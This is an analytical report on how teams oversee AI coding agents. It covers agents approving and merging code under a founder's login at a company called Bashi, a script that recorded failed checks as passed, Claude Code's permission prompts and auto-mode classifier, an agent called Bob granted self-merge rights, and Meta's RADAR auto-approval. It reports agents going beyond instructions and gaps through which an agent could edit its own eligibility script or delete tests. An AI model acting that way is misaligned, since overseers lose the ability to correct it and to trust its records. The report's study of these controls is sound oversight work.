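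Manji describes the exceptions during the security work as deliberate, so the agents were not defying the team. The weakness was that the same account could both satisfy the rule and switch it off, which would be a problem even without agents. Under another SOC 2 criterion, CC6.3, companies are expected to consider separation of duties and least privilege (no more access than the work requires) when they decide who gets access to what. Manji thinks agents made the override quick and routine.

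During one of these suspensions of enforcement, on 1 October, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. It misread the test results and recorded four merges as having passed the required check. Three had failed it, and the check had not run on the fourth before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may not have caused the failures. But the false entries went into the team's change log, which was one of Manji's sources for the history of enforcement. He used the log only for dates and causes, and checked the merges against GitHub's records.

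In the last failure, approvals no longer matched the code. Agents had built a redesign of the user interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one before. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. The orchestrator then merged the upper seven, each into the one below it, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six of the seven merged with an approval for an earlier version. Tests on those six did not start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, though all six passed.

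These merges broke no rule, because they went into working branches outside the gate. Before the combined change of 1,325 lines was merged into the main branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the required check passed. That is a reasonable way to handle a stack, but the history is misleading. It shows Manji personally merging seven changes, six of them on outdated approvals, although an agent planned and carried out the whole sequence.

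### What the engineers read

Most of the 263 merges relied on an approval from an engineer's account. On 18 October, Manji asked the two engineers, E1 and E2, five questions. When asked to rate the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, E1 gave it 3 out of 5 and E2 gave it 4. They gave lower ratings, 2 and 3, for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a given pull request.

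E1 usually reads a good part of a change but leaves the line-by-line reading to review agents, which also run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks the agents' findings, reads the review that will be posted under E1's name, and decides whether to block the change. By E1's account, then, a person makes the decision behind these approvals. Manji can't say the same of all of his, and on GitHub an approval looks the same whether or not a person decided on it.

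Both engineers found review most useful when they checked the code against something outside it. E1 ran the tests for one agent-built change five times and found one that failed in three of the runs, although the automated check had passed. The author fixed the fault before the merge. E2 mentioned trying boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often fail. E2 said review added little when it meant reading the change on its own, "like a model would". E1 said the same of re-approving a change after a routine update that left it otherwise unaltered.

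Those repeat approvals were common. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on a quarter of the pull requests because the code had changed after the review. In 29 of those cases, the update only brought in the latest version of the main branch. The strict rule worked as intended here, but it also led to many approvals that took the reviewer almost no effort and gave the team almost no information.

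If people are most useful when they test a change against outside evidence, a team could have agents read the code line by line and leave that testing to its engineers. Manji points out that a person who only validates an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. Two answers are too few to show how serious that risk is. The engineers also knew that their manager was asking and that he could probably tell who had written each answer.

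The gate also could not represent a conditional approval. Just after the study's cutoff, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that, before merging, someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counts an approval in full, whatever the accompanying text, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. E1 later opened the fix for one of them as a separate pull request. To stop a merge until a condition is met, a reviewer has to use the veto right by requesting changes.

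### Recording who decided

Manji ends with a checklist for other teams, most of which Bashi itself had not tried.

| Proposed remedy | Status at Bashi |
|---|---|
| Make merge tools read the required check itself, on the version about to merge | In use |
| Run the gate test regularly and report the results for each branch | Run once, for the study |
| Give each agent role its own identity, count only people's approvals, and let only people change the gate's settings | Untested |
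| Require approval of the latest push from someone other than whoever pushed it | Untested |
| Name the agent session in every review and merge | Untested |
| Decide which branches the gate covers | Untested |
| Log every change to the gate's settings, with who made it and why | Untested |
| Ask reviewers from time to time what they read and what they rely on | Untested as a routine |

Copilot has its own account, and each of its commits lists the person who assigned the task as co-author and links to a log of the session, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Enterprise account owners can also look up 180 days of Copilot's actions, each marked as an agent's and listed with the person who initiated it, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. At Bashi, Claude Code used Manji's login, so GitHub had no agent identity to record.

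A separate identity for the agent does not fix the approvals by itself, because the GitHub permission to open pull requests also lets an account review them. Manji therefore suggests that the team list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment, open pull requests and merge them, but their approvals would no longer satisfy the rule. This works only if agents cannot use people's logins. Each team has to decide whether to adopt such a rule, since GitHub now lets its own reviewing agent submit an approval that counts.

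Separate accounts would also let Manji approve work that he had asked an agent to do. He can't do that now because his sessions open changes under his own account, so all 185 changes needed an engineer's approval. GitHub guards against this for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval towards the required reviews. Manji mentions that rule, but nothing on his checklist would do the same for Claude Code.

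SLSA's *Source*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, sets a stricter standard. Its highest level requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected branch. If an agent opens a pull request under its own identity and one engineer approves it, only one trusted person has agreed, so a second human would also have to approve it. SLSA allows exceptions for trusted robots, such as a dependency bot, but only if no individual acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that works from one person's brief seems a poor fit for that exception. The full standard would be a heavy burden for a team of three, and Bashi's SOC 2 control does not require it.

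Better identities for agents would still not record the person's decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes "traceable identity" for agents, so that an organisation can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Bashi's transcripts already show which agent did what for most actions. The authorisation is missing, and no identity system could have supplied it, because Manji never wrote down which changes he had accepted. An agent could write "approved on Manji's instructions" in the review, but that would only be the agent's assertion. Manji concludes that a record of a decision is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel that no agent can use, such as the person's own approval from a login that agents don't hold.

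That would remove some of the convenience that made the arrangement attractive, because Manji would have to approve the engineers' changes himself or leave them to the other engineer. At the rate of the enforced period, there would be about 35 changes a week, or seven each working day. That seems manageable even for a team of three, provided that approving a change means deciding to accept it, not reading every line.

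Standards bodies have not settled how to document such decisions. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list software development as a possible test case and ask the public how an organisation can tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. In a notice for a webcast on SOC audits, KPMG says it expects forthcoming changes to the AICPA's criteria to cover AI.

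Three days after the study's cutoff, Bashi's agents were still using Manji's account. The team planned to give the agents their own identities and to adopt the rules on latest pushes, session names and branch coverage before the audit. It also planned to tell the auditor, who had not yet assessed any of the evidence, about the approvals that agents had submitted. Manji knows of one other project that found the same problem that month and moved its agent to a separate GitHub identity.

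## Claude Code users and a self-merging agent: how people extend trust

When Manji examined Bashi's records, agents were already submitting his approvals and carrying out nearly all his merges. Most Claude Code users start by delegating far less. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before editing a file or running a command. For the invoice change, it might have asked before editing the template, before running the tests and before pushing the branch, all before a colleague saw a pull request. Anthropic can count how often users approve these requests and how often they turn them off, so its figures show people handing over authority in small steps.

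### From approving each step to interrupting

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

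Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which suggests "some form of active monitoring". That is plausible, but part of the rise may come simply from turning off permission prompts. Someone who sees every prompt can stop Claude by refusing one, whereas someone who has turned them off has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if users paid no more attention than before. Some interruptions also aren't oversight. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, but in 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

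Prompts are only a small part of supervising an agent. Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes and then asked them to draw how they supervised. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), they divide the work into seven stages:

- **Plan:** the developer sets the goal, the limits and what counts as finished.
- **Monitor:** the developer follows the agent's reasoning and changes as it works.
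- **Wait:** the developer leaves the agent running and does something else. One participant watched YouTube.
- **Review:** the developer compares the finished work with what they intended.
- **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
- **Manual Fix:** the developer makes the correction directly.
- **Update Assets:** the developer records lessons in files that guide later sessions.

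Park and colleagues adapted the stages from an older framework by Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation. In Sheridan's version, the operator made a plan and then separately instructed the machine, but with a coding agent the plan usually serves as the instructions. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, in which developers described planning more carefully so that they could leave the agent alone afterwards. A user who turns off the prompts may therefore have moved their attention to the plan and the finished code. But the researchers chose the threads with the most material on supervision, which probably left out many careless users. They also did not measure whether these habits caught more mistakes.

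### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have seen so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

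A 97 per cent acceptance rate could mean that people had stopped reading, or that they read carefully and only three commands in a hundred deserved a refusal. The settings they chose are clearer evidence of how much they checked. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

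Anthropic's staff went through a similar change. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu recalled often refusing prompts when the product was new, after reading each one "extremely carefully". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar could no longer remember pressing "yes". Wu credited better models for much of the change, so the team may have had good reason to relax.

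The most direct evidence of inattention comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

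Fatigue during the session could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why more than four in five testers missed the command early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work. They were also working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. The experiment is good evidence that prompts can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often they fail in real projects.

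### A classifier in place of the prompt

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. An action can pass in one of three ways, as Anthropic describes:

1. Claude can read and search files freely, and do anything that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
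2. Claude can edit files inside the project without a check, because a person can review and undo those edits later.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. More than twenty default rules block actions such as irreversibly deleting data, sending private code elsewhere or disabling logs. In the invoice example, Claude could push the change to its working branch, but the default rules would block a push straight to the main branch or a deployment to the live shop.

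Anthropic tested the complete system on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions |
| Real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions | 52 | Allowed 17 per cent |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7 per cent |

The 17 per cent miss rate matters most for everyday use, but it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Much of the miss rate comes from the classifier's second stage. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of these cases, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, which would have brought back many of the interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user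 as having consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without meaning that Claude could overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap.

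Whether auto mode is safer depends on how carefully the user approved actions before. Anthropic concedes that for somebody who approves every action carefully, it is "arguably a regression". The user still has to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Claude Code returns to asking for permission after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user also has to judge the code, because the classifier looks for dangerous actions and would not stop a bug that prints the wrong month on every invoice. Auto mode can leave edits inside the project unchecked only because a later review can catch such errors, and that safeguard is lost if the agent also merges its own work.

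### Bob's limited right to merge

Bob is an autonomous agent built on the agent software gptme. Its owner, Erik, let it start merging some of its own pull requests in March 2026. The published account is in Bob's voice and reports Erik's views second-hand. It is useful for the details of the rules but weak evidence of how well they worked.

*Earning Merge Authority* (2026), by the agent Bob, describes how Bob ran 8 to 12 sessions a day and managed its own task queue, so it already held much of the direction right. Erik could not review the results fast enough, and in February 40 to 85 per cent of sessions ended with every available task waiting for review. On 6 March, Bob filed a request to merge three kinds of change without Erik: documentation, tests, and fixes to the system that builds and tests the code. Bob argued that these changes would do little damage if wrong, that Erik could easily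 reverse them, and that automated checks could catch most faults. Bob reports that Erik replied, "Continue."

A script accepts a pull request only if it is Bob's own work in Bob's own repository, is not a draft, has passed all its tests, and has been reviewed by Greptile, an AI code reviewer. Every file in it must also match a list of permitted locations and file types. A monitoring program runs every ten minutes, merges whatever the script accepts, and logs the time, category, test results and review for Erik. No language model makes the final decision, so Bob can't get around the rule by arguing. The log also makes clear that no person approved the change, which Bashi's records could not do. The script rates risk mainly by a file's location, whereas Meta uses a model to score each change.

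Six days after the system started, Bob's *Autonomous PR Management* (2026) set out a different division.

| Type of change | Who could merge on 10 March | Who could merge on 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documentation | Bob | Bob |
| Tests | Bob | Bob |
| Blog posts | Bob | A person |
| Build and test configuration | Bob | A person |
| Internal scripts | A person | Bob |
| Bob's operating instructions, passwords and keys | A person | A person |
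| Anything in a shared repository | A person | A person |

It is sensible to take back control of blog posts and the build configuration, because the public reads the posts and the configuration controls the tests that every later change must pass. Letting Bob merge internal scripts is harder to justify. The eligibility script, which limits what Bob may merge, is itself an internal script, and neither post lists it among the protected files. Bob could have changed it unless Erik protected it in some other way. The rule for tests also has a weakness. Bob reasons that "if tests pass, it works", but a change that deletes a difficult test also passes, leaving only Greptile to stop it.

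Bob reports that the share of blocked sessions fell from 50 to 20 per cent after self-merging began. The second figure covers only ten sessions, about a day's work, so roughly two were blocked. The rate had also been 15 to 20 per cent in January, before Bob could merge anything, so the queue may have been returning to normal. The report of no bad merges covers the same short period. At first, a fault in the eligibility script also blocked any change that Greptile had objected to, even if Greptile later passed a corrected version. No pull request went through the complete process until 16 March, six days after Bob reported the fall.

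Bob also cites a record of more than 1,700 sessions and a 98.6 per cent acceptance rate for its pull requests as grounds for trust. Like the 97 per cent rate for permission prompts, that figure measures how often people said yes. It could be high because the agent was nearly always right or because its owner was too busy to look.

Erik was also concerned that an agent free to merge small changes may produce many of them instead of one that matters. Bob calls this the "ants" problem. Bob says it audits its self-merge rate each month, but that rate would not show whether the merged changes were worth making.

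### Teams that keep every merge

*The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes Vycari, a two-founder company that is also short of time but follows a different rule. Overnight, an agent reads the list of open issues, decides which are ready to build, plans the work, writes the code for the oldest and opens a pull request. Greptile reviews the code, and the agent deals with its comments. In the morning, Hutchison decides whether the change is good enough to ship.

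Agents also write most of the issues this pipeline works on. An issue qualifies if a cheap model could fix it that night without asking a question. For larger features, a person and an agent start from a design document and build the feature together. Agents therefore hold much of the direction right for small repairs at Vycari, while the founders keep the merge right for everything the pipeline builds. Hutchison argues that an unsupervised agent can save much time or create many problems, depending on what its owners refuse to let it decide. Even so, the same toolkit includes a separate plugin that merges updates to third-party packages.

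Such updates are a common exception because they are repetitive. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes an agent that merges routine ones overnight and passes the rest to people. It says that nobody reviews the seventeenth update "as carefully as the first". If that is right, keeping a person in charge of these merges may add little scrutiny.

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) rejects even that exception. Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, a software product where 1,551 of the first 2,364 commits name a model as co-author. A written rule barred agents from merging, but one did so on 24 September. Four days later, Grazier enforced the rule with a server permission, and no agent has merged since. Agents also can't mark a task as done, choose which task comes next or answer their own requests for a decision.

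Grazier's rules also forbid agents from proposing ways for Grazier to verify less, which would rule out the request that gave Bob its merge rights. Under these rules, Whelk can grow only as fast as one person can read carefully, which Grazier considers the correct limit for software that will hold people's private data. Grazier argues that a long review queue means the tasks are too large, and keeps each branch under 1,500 hand-written lines. But Bob's queue consisted mostly of small changes, so splitting the work further would not have cleared it. Erik would have had to review faster or Bob to produce less.

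### Calibrated trust or habituation

Trust is calibrated if people give an agent more freedom where it is reliable and take it back where it is not. Habituation means people respond less to a repeated signal, whatever the risk. Either would make people approve more over time, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't show which is happening.

Some of the evidence suggests that people calibrate their trust. Users who accept nearly every command still reject 39 per cent of plans, where one wrong assumption can spoil hours of work. Erik took back control of two kinds of merge within a week. But the testers noticed fewer dangerous commands as they went through more prompts, although the danger had not changed. The same person may think hard about a plan and then click through the forty commands that follow.

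To distinguish calibrated trust from habit, researchers would need to know which approvals were mistakes. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in developers' own projects, with consent, and follow the same people from their first session to their hundredth. People whose trust is calibrated should approve more of the safe commands while still refusing the dangerous ones, whereas people acting from habit would approve more of both. Researchers could also check whether people become stricter after a serious mistake or a change of model.

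For merges, an owner could re-examine a random sample of the changes the agent accepted, without being told whether a person or the agent merged each one. Bob recommends tracking which changes a person reviewed unnecessarily and which the agent should not have merged, but gives no counts of either. According to Willison's interview, the Claude Code team has used this kind of evidence to decide where to drop human review. It did so only for less critical code, after comparing automated reviews with the faults people found for more than six months.

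## Meta: automatic approval of changes scored as low risk

Meta predicts how likely each change is to break something and uses that prediction, rather than the file's location as Bob's script does, to decide whether a person must look at it. Meta (2022) once described its policy as "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) that had merged 331,720 changes without waiting for a human reviewer.

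### Why Meta stopped requiring a reviewer

Reviewers could not keep up with the code. In the year before the paper, the amount of code in each change that people merged rose by 105.9 per cent, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the growth to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

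Some of those changes came from RACER, an agent Meta built to tidy existing code. It deletes unused functions, simplifies complicated ones and clears warnings. It follows a runbook, a set of written instructions, for each kind of job, and engineers had created more than 500 of them. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RACER also searches the codebase for such jobs and decides which to do first, so it holds the direction right for this narrow class of work. People kept the merge right, and a "wall of diffs" overloaded them. The team's remedies included giving engineers credit for these reviews and taking the length of each person's queue into account. RADAR went further by letting changes from some runbooks merge without a reviewer.

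### The Diff Risk Score

RADAR relies on a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a failure. Meta first used its Diff Risk Score to relax code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday sales when it held back changes to avoid outages. Experts used to choose which files to protect. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, calculated that the experts' list would have held back 27.3 per cent of changes and caught 38 per cent of outages. A statistical model that scored each change would have caught 60.8 per cent of outages while holding back the same number of changes. When Meta used the model over a winter holiday period, it merged 42 per cent more changes than the year before and had 52 per cent fewer outages, though other things may also have changed between the two winters.

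A later version uses a language model based on Llama, Meta's own family of models. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained it on past changes labelled by whether they had caused a serious incident. The model reads a new change's title, the author's test plan and the edited lines, and the score is the probability it assigns to the change causing such an incident. The labels are unusually reliable because Meta investigates each serious incident and records what triggered it, whereas most researchers in this field have to guess the cause from later fixes.

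Abreu and colleagues then tried the model on 181,052 later changes, with 305 incidents. The riskiest 5 per cent of changes accounted for 26.2 per cent of the incidents, the riskiest 10 per cent for 42.3 per cent, and the riskiest half for 88.5 per cent. The score has probably improved since, as Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10 per cent of changes account for 60 per cent of incidents. Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for the score, including choosing tests and reviewers. In most of these uses, it helps people decide where to look, but RADAR uses it to help decide which changes need no human review.

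### Which changes qualify

RADAR first sorts changes by author and source. Some come from codemods, scripts that make the same kind of edit in many places. People approve a codemod that follows fixed rules once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. When a language model writes a codemod's edits, RADAR checks each one because they may differ. The table gives the usual limits, where P20 means that only the 20 per cent of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify.

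| Source of the change | Condition for automatic review | Risk limit | AI reviewer reads each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | People have approved the script | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | People have vetted its configuration | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Clean 60-day record and a daily cap | P50 | Yes |
| Other eligible RACER runbook | Clean 60-day record and a daily cap | P20 | Yes |
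| Human author | Suitable role and an on-call rotation | P5 | Yes |

The limit is much stricter for people than for trusted runbooks. That is reasonable if a runbook repeats one narrow job while an engineer may change anything. But the distinction is not clear-cut, because engineers also use AI to write changes that Meta counts as human-authored.

Organisations within Meta can set their own limits. One, which the paper calls OrgA, relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone. But elsewhere the paper gives OrgA's limits as P50 and P20, so it is unclear how much the risk score affects approval there.

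A runbook qualifies based on its record over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no incidents, people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes, and enough of its changes must have been merged to judge it reliably. Trust therefore depends on the record of a particular set of instructions rather than the agent as a whole.

A clean record over 60 days is weak evidence about rare failures. In Abreu and colleagues' data, about 0.2 per cent of changes caused an incident. A runbook with that average risk would have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 merges without an incident. Adams and colleagues do not say how many merges they require. A runbook also earns its first record while people are still reviewing its changes, and those reviewers may be stopping bad changes that would be merged once approval is automatic.

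Meta limits the damage with daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. It also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas, and any runbook whose name contains certain words, such as "test". The ban on "test" is meant to stop agents from changing tests without human oversight, which Bob's rules did not prevent. Blocking by name is crude, however, since a runbook with a different name could also edit tests.

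RADAR excludes code that needs additional reviews and open-source code, although PyTorch has its own version of RADAR. It also excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. If the invoice shop were listed in the US and applied the same rule, a person might well have to review its date change, however low its risk score.

### Three checks and a delay

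An automated change that qualifies goes through three checks, unless it comes from a codemod with fixed rules. A change that fails any check goes to a person.

1. Static checks apply fixed rules, such as whether the change touches excluded code and whether it comes from an approved source.
2. The Diff Risk Score must be within the limit for that source.
3. A language model reads the code and decides whether to accept it.

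The language model accepts a change only if it can place every edit in a safe category, such as deleting unused code, adding a test or updating a comment. It must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A single risk signal rules the change out, regardless of confidence. These signals include likely bugs, security weaknesses, performance problems, and changes complex enough to take real effort to review.

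Reading the code corrects some errors that the other checks would produce. For example, a deletion across hundreds of files may be harmless despite its size, while a one-line edit may contain a serious logic error. But the model rates its own confidence, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes rated 8 turned out to be faulty, so an outsider can't tell how strict the requirement is.

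Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set period and go ahead unless a person rejects them, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The paper does not give the length of the delay or the number of changes that people rejected. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, and at that volume the delay helps only if somebody knows which changes to check.

### Deferred review

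RADAR offers deferred review for changes by human authors, in which a colleague reads the change after it has merged. The change must pass similar checks, including the P5 limit, and the author must hold a suitable job or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. Engineering interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, so that a team is already responsible for handling failures.

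A second step applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive the later review as well. Adams and colleagues do not list these criteria. The change's author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

With deferred review, the colleague still learns about the code and can ask for a correction, but can no longer veto the change before it takes effect. That may be acceptable at Meta, which releases code in stages, watches for problems and can undo a change quickly. The invoice shop could undo its date change just as quickly, but it could not take back the invoices it had already sent.

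Deferred reviews could also show how often RADAR misses faults that would have led colleagues to block a change, but the paper does not report how many of these reviews took place or what they found. When Meta waives the review, colleagues also lose a chance to learn from the change. Adams and colleagues say the trade-off is favourable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those that people usually review, but they do not include the network analysis behind this claim.

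### What Meta reports

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 62 per cent of them. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes at one third the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Both versions of the paper give one third for reverts, so the figure of one thirteenth in an online explainer, *RADAR: The Paper, Explained* (2026), appears to be a mistake.

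The paper does not make clear how Meta calculated these rates, and they may be too low. The results tables give them "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which would include the 203,570 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. A change that never merges can't cause an incident or need a revert. If Meta counted only failures among the 331,720 merged changes but divided by all 535,290 reviewed changes, and used merged changes for the comparison group, the rates are too low. Corrected, they would be about half the usual rate for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents, which would still be a large difference.

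The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70 per cent. It could also mean that changes with human review took 330 per cent longer, which would make the reduction about 77 per cent. Adams and colleagues do not give the times themselves. They also report a 35 per cent fall in the median time spent in review. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with those that people reviewed, and RADAR's simpler changes would probably have closed sooner anyway.

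Meta also relaxed one risk limit from P25 to P50, and the paper concludes that this let more changes through without making them less safe. RADAR now approves 60.31 per cent of eligible changes, but the paper gives no earlier rate for comparison. The revert and incident rates cover all the changes together, so they can't show whether safety changed when Meta relaxed the limit.

### How much of the safety record is selection

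RADAR is designed to pick safe changes, so the changes it picks should cause fewer incidents than the rest even if human review makes no difference. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that 20 of every 10,000 changes cause an incident, close to the rate in Abreu and colleagues' data, and that the riskiest 10 per cent of changes cause 60 per cent of the incidents.

| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
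|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10 per cent | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2 per cent |
| The rest | 9,000 | 8 | 0.089 per cent |

Sorting changes by risk is enough to give the riskiest group 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest, even if reviewers treat both groups the same. A company that merged the 9,000 automatically and gave the other 1,000 to its best engineers could report that automatic approval was far safer, even if its engineers had prevented several more incidents.

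The P50 limit for trusted runbooks allows a rougher check on Meta's figure of one fiftieth. In the 2024 test, the safer half of changes caused 11.5 per cent of incidents, so its incident rate was about one eighth of the riskier half's. Meta's figure is much lower, which suggests that the risk score does not explain the whole difference. RADAR's other rules also select safe changes, by excluding sensitive code and favouring runbooks that do simple clean-up work. Some of the difference may also come from RADAR preventing incidents, as when the AI reviewer finds a bug and sends the change to a person. The published figures don't show how much comes from selecting safe changes and how much from preventing incidents.

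Adams and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups could affect the results, but they conclude that a system like RADAR can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety". To know that, they would need to know what would have happened if people had reviewed the same changes.

A footnote in the paper covers the incidents that RADAR's changes caused. Experts examined all of them and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none. This is the paper's best evidence for RADAR, because it concerns changes that no longer had a human reviewer. Hindsight usually makes a fault look easier to spot, so the experts were, if anything, likely to overestimate what a reviewer would have caught. The finding also fits Bacchelli and Bird's classification of review comments, in which a small share concerned defects.

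But the finding probably rests on few cases, though the paper does not give the number of incidents. If about 0.2 per cent of other changes cause an incident, one fiftieth of that rate implies roughly 13 incidents among the merged changes, or 21 if Meta calculated the rate over all reviewed changes. With none of 13 incidents judged catchable, the true share that a reviewer would catch could still be as high as a fifth. The paper does not identify the experts or explain how they reached their judgements.

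### What a randomised test would need

Meta could test RADAR more directly by taking changes that have passed every check and randomly choosing which ones also need a person's approval, so that the two groups differ only in human review. Meta would have to count incidents, reverts and later fixes in both groups, and have someone who doesn't know which group each change was in decide which change caused each incident. It would also have to include the changes that reviewers rejected, because leaving them out would make the reviewed group look safer or more dangerous than it is.

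The comparison would need a very large sample because only about one RADAR change in 25,000 causes an incident (one fiftieth of 0.2 per cent). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, Meta would need about 590,000 changes in each group. Meta built RADAR to avoid having people review changes it scores as low risk, but the comparison would require them to review about 590,000 of those changes.

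A test on somewhat riskier changes would be much smaller. In the 2024 data, changes between the 50th and 90th percentiles of risk caused incidents at roughly the average rate. Meta would need about 12,000 of them in each group to detect a rise in that rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. If the rate did double, the test would cause about 24 extra incidents, though Meta could limit the harm by stopping early. The test would show whether Meta could safely raise its limits, but it would provide less evidence about the changes RADAR already merges.

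Meta could also use its existing records to compare many changes just under the P50 limit with changes just over it. The two groups are almost equally risky, but RADAR may merge the first automatically while a person reviews the second. This comparison would remove much of the selection bias, provided that authors had not adjusted their changes to get under the limit. Incidents are rare, so the main measure would probably have to be reverts and later fixes.

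### The same score used to add a reviewer

Meta has run a randomised experiment on human review that tested adding a reviewer rather than removing one. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe it in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The experiment covered 15,794 changes over five weeks, the riskiest 5 per cent by Diff Risk Score. About half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the author's work and the files involved. If the author tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, they saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

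| Outcome | Difference with the extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Changes the author abandoned | 13.09 per cent more |
| Changes whose final version was no longer high-risk | 9.56 per cent more |
| Reviewers' comments | 6.18 per cent more |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | 0.97 per cent more |
| Time from publication to merge | 0.45 per cent more |
| Rejections by reviewers | No detectable difference |

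The extra reviewers had an effect without using the veto more often. Paraspatki and colleagues suggest that reviewers' comments led authors to withdraw changes themselves. This added very little time, which is a good reason to focus reviewers on the changes with the highest risk scores. But it's unclear whether the reviewer or the warning made the difference, because the experiment introduced them together. Some authors may have reconsidered simply because they saw a warning that their change was risky.

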